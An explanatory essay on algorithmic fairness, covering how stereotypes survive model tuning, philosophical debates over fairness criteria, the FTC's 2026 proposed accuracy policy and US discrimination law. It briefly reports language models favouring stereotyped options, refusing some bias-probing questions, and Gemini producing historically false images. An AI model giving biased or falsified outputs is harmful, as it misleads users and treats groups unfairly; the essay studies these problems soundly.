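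Part of that gap came from wording, such as "empathetic" in the women's versions and "decisive" in the men's. Keita and colleagues separated the effect of wording from that of the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. Where those identifiers had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

Salary estimates pose the same problem as pictures of nurses. Since women often earn less than men, a lower estimate for a woman might be an accurate forecast, but it would be an unfair recommendation. An employer who used the forecast to set her salary would be treating it as a recommendation.

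Gaps of one or two points are also easy to confuse with other quirks of the models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit covering hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and the order of the options had about as much effect as demographics.

### Does tuning remove an association or only its expression?

Most of the evidence suggests that tuning leaves stereotypes in the model and changes when they appear. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved copies of models from different stages of training. It measured how often a model rated a stereotyped sentence, such as one about lazy Italians, as more probable than a version with the stereotype reversed. In one small model, most of this preference developed in the first 7% of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Later training changed it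 little overall.

They also compared the internals of three small models before and after fairness and other tuning. They disrupted the activations for the group's name, which weakened the preference for the stereotype, and then restored some of the original activations. Activations from the untuned version restored the tuned model's preference about as well as the tuned model's own did, and vice versa. This suggests that tuning left the internal representation of the stereotype largely intact. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found something similar for party politics in Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model wrote balanced text, but the internal structure survived.

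Yahia and colleagues studied models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the ones whose internals they examined were about a tenth that size, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial systems. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, by looking only at their answers. The models refused 13.6% of fill-in-the-blank questions that linked racial groups to insulting descriptions and 3.4% of those that linked them to flattering ones, though both kinds of question can express the same ranking of groups. On direct questions about whom to give authority or resources, the models chose the stereotyped option in 98% of the cases they answered. This result fits poorly with the paper's broader claim that models counter stereotypes when a question is obviously about bias.

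Stereotypes that survive tuning also can't explain why so many models now favour Black and female applicants, because that preference runs against the older pattern in both GPT-3.5-turbo and human employers. Tuning probably created the preference, which would mean it can add a new bias as well as hide an old one. The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the relevant examples, but nobody has isolated the cause this way.

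Removing every association wouldn't be sensible. Wang and colleagues note that a model can't recognise the stereotype without knowing that people associate women with shopping. An association is a problem when it affects an answer where it shouldn't, and the hiring results show that a developer can't tell whether it does from a few simple prompts.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to begin during pre-training, but their own experiments show how difficult that would be. They compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Removing Reddit posts from one mixture moved the gender scores closer to balance on two tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions on those tests, so a developer couldn't tell whether racial bias had decreased or increased.

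## Do fairness constraints misread how models turn uncertainty into outputs?

Some critics think a fairness constraint would be a mistake even if developers could enforce it exactly and without trade-offs. In their view, people who ask for one misunderstand what a model's outputs are. The critics, who include statisticians, a philosopher and a political geographer, disagree about what the misunderstanding is.

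### Equal risks and unequal treatment

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered but never passed a bill that would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups. In the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel give a statistical argument that a court following such a rule would have to treat equally dangerous people differently.

As with loans, the best cutoff depends on the consequences of each decision. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the court should detain anyone whose risk of committing one is above 25%. This calculation doesn't depend on race, so a court that uses a different cutoff for each race will make some decisions that are wrong by its own standards.

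In the Broward County records, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With a single cutoff of 25%, the false positive rates differ because the two groups' risks are distributed differently. The optimal cutoffs that equalise these rates are 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper's text swaps these figures, but that must be a slip, because it later describes white defendants as facing the stricter cutoff.) The court would then jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Equal opportunity has the same effect in the loan example, where some people in A with a score of 0.6 are denied loans while people in B with a score of 0.4 receive them.

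Corbett-Davies and Goel also think that false positive rates are a poor guide to how well a model works for a group. Hardt and colleagues hoped that requiring equal error rates would encourage decision-makers to collect better data on the group with more errors. But the Broward County predictions were already slightly better for Black defendants. A randomly chosen Black reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen Black non-reoffender 76% of the time, compared with 75% for white defendants. The court could lower the Black false positive rate by making its predictions worse. When the researchers blurred Black defendants' scores by replacing them with averages, more people fell below the cutoff, because the group's average risk was only 21%. The two groups' false positive rates became equal when the 76% had dropped to 57%, not much better than guessing.

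The rates can also change when the lender's decisions about the original applicants stay the same. Suppose another 800 people in A apply, none of them has any chance of repaying, and the lender refuses them all. A's false positive rate falls from 50% (200 out of 400 defaulters) to 16.7% (200 out of 1,200), the same as B's.

This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of a double standard. The best reply is that two people have "equal risk" only according to the features somebody chose to record. The 2018 paper acknowledges that these features determine how a group's risks spread out around their average. With the rent records from the earlier example, the lender can split the 300 people in B who scored 0.4 into 100 reliable tenants who score 0.8 and 200 others who score 0.2. The 100 reliable tenants now pass the lender's usual cutoff of 0.5. This raises the true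 positive rate in B from 50% to 70% and shrinks the gap with A from 33 percentage points to 13, without any fairness constraint.

So some of the people at 0.4 were better risks than the people at 0.6, and lending to them was not unfair to anyone in A. But this is only a weak defense of the constraint, because a lender would do better to get the rent records than to enforce equal opportunity without them. Without the records, it chooses 167 of the 300 by lot. On average, it turns away 44 of the reliable tenants and lends to 111 of the others.

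The choice of outcome matters in the same way. The figures of 21% and 12% count arrests, which depend partly on whom the police watch. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and advise developers to predict outcomes less prone to this error, such as arrests for violent rather than minor crimes. Both they and their critics want better scores, but they disagree about what to do when nobody can get them. The critics have a point here, because a court that relies on arrest records can't be sure that two defendants pose the same risk.

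Using a single cutoff also means assuming that a mistake does the same damage whoever suffers it. The 2023 version of the paper gives more weight to this issue and recommends judging each policy by its consequences. In its example of diabetes screening, there are enough tests for everybody, so the right cutoff is the one that best serves each patient. In its other example, the college described earlier, the right cutoffs depend on how much diversity is worth. The charge that constraints treat equals unequally is therefore convincing for screening, but weaker for college places, or for loans when the lender can't afford to approve every good applicant.

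### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) invents a case to avoid the disputes about records that real cases always involve. Each person gets a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict how each person's coin will land, the predictor uses the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

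In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. For simplicity, the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads, out of everyone | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads, out of those whose coin lands heads | 90% | 60% |
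| Predicted heads, out of those whose coin lands tails | 30% | 40% |
| Coin lands heads, out of those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct predictions | 80% | 60% |
| Average score, coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor is wrong about 12 of the 40 people, but no other method could be expected to do better. It ignores which room a person is in, yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, satisfying only calibration within groups. The violations arise because Room A has more clear cases, with labels further from 0.5, even though the rooms have equal base rates. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, by which he means not treating individuals unfairly because of their group.

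If 40 people with these coins are randomly assigned to two rooms of 20, the chance of exactly this division is about 1 in 138 billion. The argument still holds, because one possible case is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. But an auditor who found two such rooms would be right to suspect that the people weren't sorted by chance. Hedden accepts that violating a criterion may be some evidence of unfairness, and that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and therefore the features a model uses.

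Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the labels in Hedden's case are unlike almost any prediction about a human being. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant, so it looks at what similar defendants did. Viganò and colleagues argue that people have a right to be treated as individuals, which predictions from other people's data may violate. Other considerations can outweigh this right, but such predictions may then have to meet extra conditions, including some of the criteria that Hedden rejects. Hertweck (2023), in a summary of the paper, concludes only that the criteria could still be necessary for some machine learning systems and that Hedden's case doesn't settle whether they are.

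Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* answers this with an example. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, and every coin in a batch has the same bias. Someone tosses a few coins from each batch and labels the rest with the bias those tosses suggest. Each person's score now comes from other people's coins, but the predictor seems no less fair than before.

The answer counts against the claim that using other people's data makes the moral difference. It also helps to show that the difference depends on whether more information could distinguish the cases. Hedden's coins have only aleatoric uncertainty, because two coins from one batch are alike and no further information could distinguish them. Two loan applicants with a score of 0.6 may differ in many ways that the lender never recorded, so the lender can rarely be sure that its uncertainty about them is only aleatoric.

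Another reply draws on the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who wrote in 2020, before Hedden's paper came out. As Fleisher describes her view, calibration concerns what we should believe about a person, while error rates concern what we should do. Hedden's case is about beliefs. He points out that one could attach prizes to the predictions without making anything unfair, which seems right for people in randomly chosen rooms. It is much less obvious for defendants whose group has suffered from earlier bad decisions, because the same error may harm them more. Hellman's distinction explains how a score can be good evidence while a court still has reasons to care about whom its mistakes harm.

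Calibration may not be necessary for fairness either. Fleisher imagines a city deciding which houses to treat for lead paint. Treatment is cheap, and missing a case could poison a child, so the city's software gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners, and the score violates calibration. But nobody has grounds for complaint, because every house gets treated. This case is less convincing than the coins, because giving every house a 10 is a decision to treat them all, and Hedden was talking about predictions. Lippert-Rasmussen also doubts the criterion, arguing in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we don't normally think an uncalibrated judgement is unfairly biased when people make it, for example in hiring.

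### Treating the criteria as evidence

Fleisher thinks both sides have asked too much of the criteria. An auditor who declares a system unfair because it violates a criterion treats that criterion as necessary for fairness, while a developer who enforces it during training and then calls the system fair treats it as sufficient. Fleisher suggests that a criterion instead provides evidence, as a fingerprint on a murder weapon is evidence of guilt even though a murderer might wear gloves and an innocent person might have owned the knife.

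The strength of the evidence depends on what one would expect to see if the system were fair. Given the scores in the loan example, one would expect false positive rates of 50% and 16.7% from a lender that applies one cutoff to everybody, so those rates are not evidence of a double standard. They may still be evidence that something unfair contributed to the groups' base rates of 60% and 40%. Fleisher similarly argues that in a just society, the COMPAS score could be calibrated and also have equal false positive rates, so its failure to do both points to injustice somewhere, even if not in the software.

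If a criterion is only evidence of fairness, enforcing it can amount to tampering with the evidence. Fleisher calls this "news management", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. For example, Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores, which would have removed the sign of unfairness that ProPublica found but left Black defendants no better off. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about the group cutoffs of Hardt and colleagues. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.) It finds that enforcing a fairness metric often fails to produce the intended fair outcomes and can harm the people it was meant to protect.

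Some constraints remove a problem as well as the sign of it. Recalibrating a model does this when faults in its training data have left it badly calibrated for one group. The drawback of Fleisher's view is that a regulator who follows it must find out why a gap exists before acting, which takes longer than checking a number. The view is still the best account here because it explains both why ProPublica was right to be alarmed by the error rates and why equalising them might have achieved nothing.

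### Can an output be free of bias?

Corbett-Davies, Goel and Hedden think a model can be fair if it estimates risk properly. The political geographer Louise Amoore doubts that any learned output could be neutral. In her book *Cloud Ethics* (2020), she argues that people who demand the removal of bias misunderstand how learning algorithms work. She writes that algorithms "categorically require bias and assumption to function in the world" (quoted in Guha's review, *Louise Amoore, ‘Cloud Ethics’*).

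"Bias" has a technical meaning as well as a moral one. Suppose a lender's records cover people who earn $30,000 and people who earn $50,000, and someone who earns $40,000 applies. The records alone don't determine how likely this person is to repay. The algorithm needs an assumption, such as that people with similar incomes behave similarly. Computer scientists call such an assumption a bias, and without any, a model could only repeat its training data.

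Amoore also rejects the idea that an algorithm is a list of steps from which an engineer could delete the prejudiced one. What a model has learned is spread across the relations between its parts. Guha gives an example from the scholar Safiya Noble. Google changed its results for "black girls" after learning that they were sexualised, but searches for Asian girls and Latinas still had the same problem. Amoore's objection also fits the finding that fairness tuning tends to change only when a language model's stereotypes appear, leaving the stereotypes themselves in the model.

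Amoore's other main claim is that an algorithm takes a situation that could turn out in many ways and ends up "reducing the multiplicity of potentials into a single output". When the lender approves someone with a score of 0.6, the approval doesn't show the 40% chance of a default. Amoore wants people to keep this doubt in mind by asking, at each point where the developers made a choice, what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

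The argument about bias depends partly on the two meanings of the word. A model needs some assumptions, but that doesn't mean it needs any particular one. It can assume that people with similar incomes repay similarly without assuming that women make bad engineers. Amoore uses this ambiguity deliberately. In her reply to critics, published in a forum on *Cloud Ethics* that Dwyer and O'Grady introduced, she writes that unsettling the word made her ask how "bias" had come to mean "not neutral". That is a good question to ask a company that advertises unbiased software, but most fairness constraints don't assume that any output is neutral. A rule that caps the gap in approval rates at 10 points compares a lender's possible outputs and excludes some of them, and those it allows may also rest on contestable assumptions. Amoore's point counts equally against anyone, including regulators, who treats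 the unconstrained output as neutral.

The claim that a single output hides uncertainty is true of decisions but not of scores. A calibrated score of 0.6 preserves the uncertainty, and the lender discards it by applying a cutoff. A loan officer would also have to discard it, because each application must be either approved or denied.

What Amoore would have people do is less clear. She calls the registers in which Amsterdam and Helsinki list their algorithms important but insufficient, because she doubts that anyone can give a complete account of a learned model. She would ask for partial accounts of how it came about. She is also wary of apparent victories, such as Amazon's suspension of police use of its face recognition software, after which she thought people should ask which other forms of recognition would spread as a result. Emily Gilbert, a reviewer in the forum, wonders whether Amoore's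 approach avoids holding anybody responsible for harm. Another reviewer, Pip Thornton, thinks the focus should be on the big technology companies that own the systems. Amoore replies that naming one guilty party can let the same practices continue elsewhere.

Amoore's clearest recommendation is to resist predictions that decide a person's future from attributes they share with others. Her example is the British students who protested in August 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their exams and the exam regulator adjusted the grades their teachers had given them using, among other things, the results of earlier pupils at the same school. For Amoore, the prediction itself was the harm, and no correction for bias would have removed it. The government gave in and used the teachers' grades, which shows that refusing an algorithm can work when there is an acceptable alternative. But a teacher's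 grade also turns many possible results into one, and a lender with money for 1,000 loans has to choose borrowers somehow. Amoore gives good reasons to ask whether an institution should predict at all, but she offers very little help to an institution that has decided it must.

### Fairness as a kind of randomness

In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2025) also argue that there is no neutral starting point, but on mathematical grounds. The most common group criteria all require one thing to be statistically independent of another. Demographic parity, for example, requires decisions to be independent of group membership. Derr and Williamson take their definition of "independent", as applied to actual people, from a theory of probability that Richard von Mises proposed around 1919.

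Write the lender's decisions as a long sequence of 1s for approvals and 0s for refusals. A selection rule picks out some places in the sequence, such as every tenth applicant. In von Mises's theory, the sequence is random relative to that rule if, as it continues without end,

share of 1s at the selected places = share of 1s in the whole sequence

A gambler betting on the next decision would then gain nothing by using the rule to choose when to bet. With a single cutoff of 0.5, half of all applicants get a loan. A gambler who bets on approval only when the applicant is in A wins 70% of the time, so the decisions aren't random relative to the group. If the lender approves 500 people in each group, this strategy wins half the time, so the decisions are random relative to the group, which is equivalent to demographic parity. They are still easy to predict from the scores, because the lender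 approves everyone with a score of 0.8.

Derr and Williamson sum this up as "Randomness is fairness. Fairness is randomness." A sequence can be random only relative to some list of rules, so decisions can be fair only relative to some list of groups. No sequence containing both approvals and rejections is random relative to every rule, because one rule selects exactly the people who were approved. Data that were "perfectly fair" to every conceivable group would therefore have to give everyone the same outcome. Some mathematicians have tried to give randomness a single definition by allowing only rules that a computer could carry out. Under that definition, fairness would mean favouring no computable group, and it is unclear why those groups should matter morally.

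It follows that someone must choose the groups, and that the data can't determine them. This is correct but less surprising than the slogan suggests, because the equivalence follows directly from the definitions. Derr and Williamson say so, and they regard the equivalence partly as a sign of how narrow these criteria are. The slogan and their description of fair predictors as "randomizers" can also mislead, because a fair predictor needn't decide anything at random. The blinded lender approved people by their score and by whether they lived in the north or south of the city, and its decisions satisfied demographic parity without any use of chance.

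The argument is a weak objection to fairness constraints. Choosing to compare A with B is a moral decision, but once somebody has made it, the approval rates of 70% and 30% are facts about the lender. Weather forecasters also choose what to count as rain, and their forecasts can still be wrong. The argument does refute the idea that a developer could find or build a dataset that is simply fair. It also means that whoever writes the constraint must defend the choice of groups with reasons from outside mathematics. Derr and Williamson's definition uses infinite sequences, but a real lender could achieve only approximate independence, and they leave open how to handle that.

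### What the formulas leave out

As Hardt and colleagues proved, the statistical criteria can't always determine whether a lender discriminates. They also can't identify the remedy, which depends on why the base rates differ. If the lender has lost records of payments by people in B, it can correct its records. If employers refuse to hire people in B, the lender can't do much about it. And if people in B are just younger and have had less time to save, it is not obvious that anybody has done anything wrong.

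Fazelpour and Lipton generalize this criticism in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. They compare fairness research to "ideal theory" in political philosophy, which describes a perfectly just society and measures how far the real one falls short. Researchers pick an equality that a just world might have and train a model to produce it, leaving out how the inequality arose, who is responsible for correcting it, and how the correction will affect people. Green and Hu, in *The Myth in the Methodology* (2018), also object to treating fairness as a mathematical property that a model can have apart from its social setting.

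Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the debate about whether algorithms can be fair "misses the mark". In Narayanan's view, an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so one has to examine the organisation that uses the algorithm and the politics around it. Lending supports this view because the same approval rates can help or harm a group over time, depending on how a default affects borrowers.

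"Nebulous" is too strong for some cases, though. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the American health care software by checking whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. This was a calibration test that used illness in place of the cost the software predicted. They found that sicker people were missing out on care, and this led them to a better outcome to predict. The calibration formula doesn't determine which outcome to use, but once they had thought of illness, a simple comparison between two groups was enough to find the harm.

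## Is an unconstrained output the more truthful one?

Since 2025, the American government has argued that some fairness constraints make models less truthful. The argument assumes that an unconstrained model would answer accurately and that constraints make it less accurate. President Trump based two executive orders on this idea. Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The order objects to ideas including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, and to an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini did.

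Order 14365 of December 2025 extends the argument to state laws that bind private companies. It warns that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could "force AI models to produce false results". It also directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Trump's wording assumes that the outputs were truthful before anyone altered them, which critics dispute.

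### The FTC's argument

The FTC responded on July 1, 2026 with a proposal, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its reasoning, as set out by Arnold & Porter and by PPC Land, a marketing news site, runs as follows:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.
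2. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Anthropic has advertised Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", for example, and xAI has called its chatbot Grok "truth-seeking".
3. Consumers rely on this. The FTC cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check a model's answers any further.
4. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other aim is therefore likely to deceive its users.
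5. Wanting to comply with a state law is no excuse. If a state law requires a company to deceive its customers, the federal ban overrides it.

The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". Hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of their technical limits, are exempt, but a company may still break the law by understating how often they happen. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks are also exempt. So the FTC objects to the hidden aim rather than the inaccuracy. A chatbot that gets 30% of its answers wrong could be legal, while one that gets 5% wrong could be illegal if its developer had secretly arranged those errors.

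A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its other aims. A sentence buried in the terms of service is not enough, and the disclosure has to be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what users expect. Arnold & Porter say it is unclear whether a company could simply state that it designs its outputs to comply with discrimination law.

The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August 2026, and there is no sign of a final version as of early December. Even a final version would only announce how the FTC intends to apply existing law. The law firm BCLP notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give.

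Some public comments supported the proposal. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a foreign policy institute, calls it "an important step" in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). The comment also cites evidence that people rely on AI answers, including a Pew Research Center finding that users click on the sources cited in an AI search summary only 1% of the time. The foundation wants the FTC to go further and require companies to disclose when answers depend on propaganda from hostile governments.

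Free-market groups were less enthusiastic. The R Street Institute, in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), agrees with the FTC that differing state laws burden companies, but objects to a federal agency policing algorithms' outputs. In *Public Comment* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño similarly see no gain in "trading many regulators for one" if that one still burdens innovation and expression.

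### Does a model have an untouched state?

Many critics reply that there is no unconstrained output to return to. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by lawyers at ZwillGen, argues that a model doesn't exist before its developers make decisions about it, and that it is "design choices (or 'steering') all the way down". After only its initial training, a language model may repeat a mistake because it is common. In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) add that such a model is no use for many tasks until developers train it further, and that this training always involves human preferences.

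The evidence on chatbot training fits badly with the idea that models are truthful by default. All six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared became more accurate after that training, but their probabilities became less reliable. FDD's comment also fits badly with that idea, even though it supports the FTC. It explains that state media are free and plentiful online, so models absorb propaganda without any developer wanting them to.

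This is a good reply to the executive order, which refers to altering outputs that are already truthful. It is less effective against the FTC, whose theory doesn't depend on there being an unaltered model. The FTC only has to compare the answer a company's system gives with the answer it would have given if the company had pursued accuracy as advertised. Researchers can sometimes make that comparison, as Goel and colleagues did when they suppressed the refusal activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and recovered most of the right answers that an ethical limit had blocked.

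ZwillGen also objects that there is often no best output to compare with. Its lawyers asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three listed Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT listed Albert Einstein where Claude and Gemini listed Henry Ford, and none of these lists is wrong. The lawyers also ask how the FTC would judge a developer that trains a model to stop flattering its users. This training may override what users want, but it probably makes the answers more accurate.

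### When does a constraint make an output less true?

The FTC's argument is strongest when someone can check the answer to a question. Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers were historically false, and Wang and colleagues found that prompts against stereotyping made models somewhat worse at factual questions about groups. The three digital rights groups call accuracy "incoherent" as a standard for language models, but they concede that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. An agency could limit itself to judging those facts.

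Reducing bias can also make checkable answers more accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early face recognition systems, which learned mostly from pictures of white men and made more mistakes about everybody else. Better training data corrected many of those mistakes. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, says the FTC has created a "false dichotomy" between accuracy and compliance with discrimination law. It cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted male candidates because men looked for jobs more aggressively, whatever their qualifications. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

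These critics are right that the two aims can go together, but some of them overstate it. ZwillGen says face recognition now works equally well for all groups, but the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), which also opposes the statement, says, citing a 2024 National Academies report, that such systems have been less accurate for women and for Black and Asian people. More importantly, adding missing faces to the training data is very different from requiring equal approval rates. When the records are correct and the groups' base rates differ, equal approval rates reduce accuracy, as the loan example and the bail estimates showed.

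When the output is a probability, refusing someone with a calibrated score of 0.6 doesn't make the score false, because a refusal is a decision, not a claim. Using separate cutoffs to achieve equal opportunity therefore lowers the lender's accuracy without making any score false. Reweighing changes the scores themselves, so the same number means a different chance of repayment in A than in B. If a developer sold those scores to banks as chances of repayment without telling them about the change, the banks would have good reason to feel deceived.

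An unconstrained output can mislead people too. Obermeyer and colleagues examined American health software that nobody had steered towards an ideological aim. Health systems misjudged how ill patients were because they treated the software's cost predictions as a measure of illness. Predicting illness instead would have made the output more truthful about what they wanted to know.

For open requests, such as a picture of a nurse or a list of influential people, there are several reasonable answers, and accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them. A company can still lie about how it chose. If it advertised its list as the consensus of historians while secretly excluding every Republican, it would deceive users even if everyone on the list was influential. The digital rights groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly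 designs it to do another. Both sides therefore agree about outright lies, but they disagree about whether a company that calls its chatbot helpful or accurate has promised that it designed the chatbot with no other aims.

The FTC has little evidence that consumers hear such a promise. The Lawyers' Committee notes that the statement doesn't cite any case in which a company deceived a consumer by complying with civil rights law or state AI rules. The digital rights groups find no survey or complaint data in it either, and argue that the marketing slogans it quotes promise different things. A company that promises to be "safe, accurate, and secure" is already telling users that it has more than one aim. The ACLU thinks consumers expect AI systems to obey discrimination law, and cites a survey in which 91% of British adults said that AI should treat people fairly. But that survey measured what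 British adults want, so it doesn't show what American users think they are getting. The FTC itself says only that truth and accuracy are "in many cases implicit objectives" of a request, as quoted by TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group. That is plausible for a medical question, but much less so for a request for a poem.

### What does American discrimination law require?

The state laws that worry the FTC build on the older idea of disparate impact, which American law distinguishes from disparate treatment. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. A rule has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages one group, and it is illegal without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court adopted this idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a school diploma and test scores for better jobs,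 which excluded many more Black workers than white ones, and it couldn't show that either requirement measured the ability to do the work.

In a hiring case today, the worker must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

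The four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines sets a threshold for the disparity. A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and courts also consider whether a gap could be due to chance. The lender in the loan example fails this test. To pass it with 1,000 loans, the lender would have to approve about 556 people in A and 444 in B. Doing so with separate cutoffs would lower accuracy by about 3 points and treat applicants differently because of their group. In 1991, Congress banned employers from using different cutoffs on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

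Searching for a less discriminatory alternative often means looking for better information. Suppose the lender obtains the rent records described earlier, keeps its single cutoff and approves the 100 reliable tenants in B whom it used to refuse. B's approval rate rises from 43% to 57% of A's, and the lender's accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. The new model still fails the four-fifths rule, but the lender would struggle to justify keeping the old one, which has no legal presumption of accuracy just because it was trained first.

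An alternative this good doesn't always exist, but a company has to search to find out. Singh and Castillo found better alternatives to the official risk tool in Catalan prisons. Disparate-impact law gives companies a reason to search.

The federal government has been retreating from disparate-impact law. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

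An executive order can't repeal a statute, however, and people can still sue employers. The ACLU points to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed disparate-impact claims to go ahead against a company that makes software for screening job applicants. The plaintiff had applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software without success. States and cities also have their own rules. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish each group's selection rate as a share of the highest group's, but it sets no minimum. The Lawyers' Committee fears that the FTC's theory could make companies liable for following long-standing civil rights laws, not just new rules about AI.

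### Colorado's law

Colorado passed the best-known state AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. The FTC objected that this made developers responsible for disparities from customers' foreseeable use of their products, and so gave developers a reason to alter the outputs.

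The law never took effect. According to PPC Land, xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law was unconstitutional. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, claiming that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate. Three days later, the court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the law, or any law amending it, until the state finished writing its rules and the court ruled on the challenge.

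Colorado's legislators then replaced the state's AI Act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the new law to May 14. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers have to document their tools, and the companies that use them have to notify the people affected. The new law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Instead, it sets rules for dividing the blame when someone sues under existing discrimination law, and it makes developers liable only for uses they intended, marketed or otherwise arranged for. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

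The ban that had prompted the executive order was gone by the time the FTC published its statement, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" its law but said that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". This is hard to accept, because nothing in the new law specifies what a model should output. A developer might still adjust its model's outputs out of fear of a discrimination suit, but it could already face such suits before Colorado had any AI law.

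The FTC's claim to override state law also looks weak. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the FTC holds that a state law requiring a company to deceive its consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. But courts find a conflict only if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. Obeying both seems possible, because under the FTC's own disclosure route a company could follow the state law and tell its users so. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might instead argue obstruction, on the grounds that state laws push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court has yet ruled on either theory.

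The digital rights groups doubt that the FTC could settle the matter with a policy statement. They cite a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order against Comcast because the agency had based it on its own policy statement, and such statements don't give an agency new powers. They also note that in Order 14365, Trump separately asks for legislation to override state AI laws, which he would have little need for if the FTC could override them alone.

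Their other main objection is that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about a model's output, much as it protects a newspaper's choices about what to print. The same argument could also threaten state laws if courts treated every output as speech. The ACLU distinguishes outputs by how people use them. A chatbot's essay about discrimination is speech, but rejecting a job applicant is conduct, and states have long regulated discriminatory conduct. That distinction would protect most of SB 26-189, which is about decisions. It is harder to apply when an employer asks a chatbot to assess a candidate and then follows the assessment.

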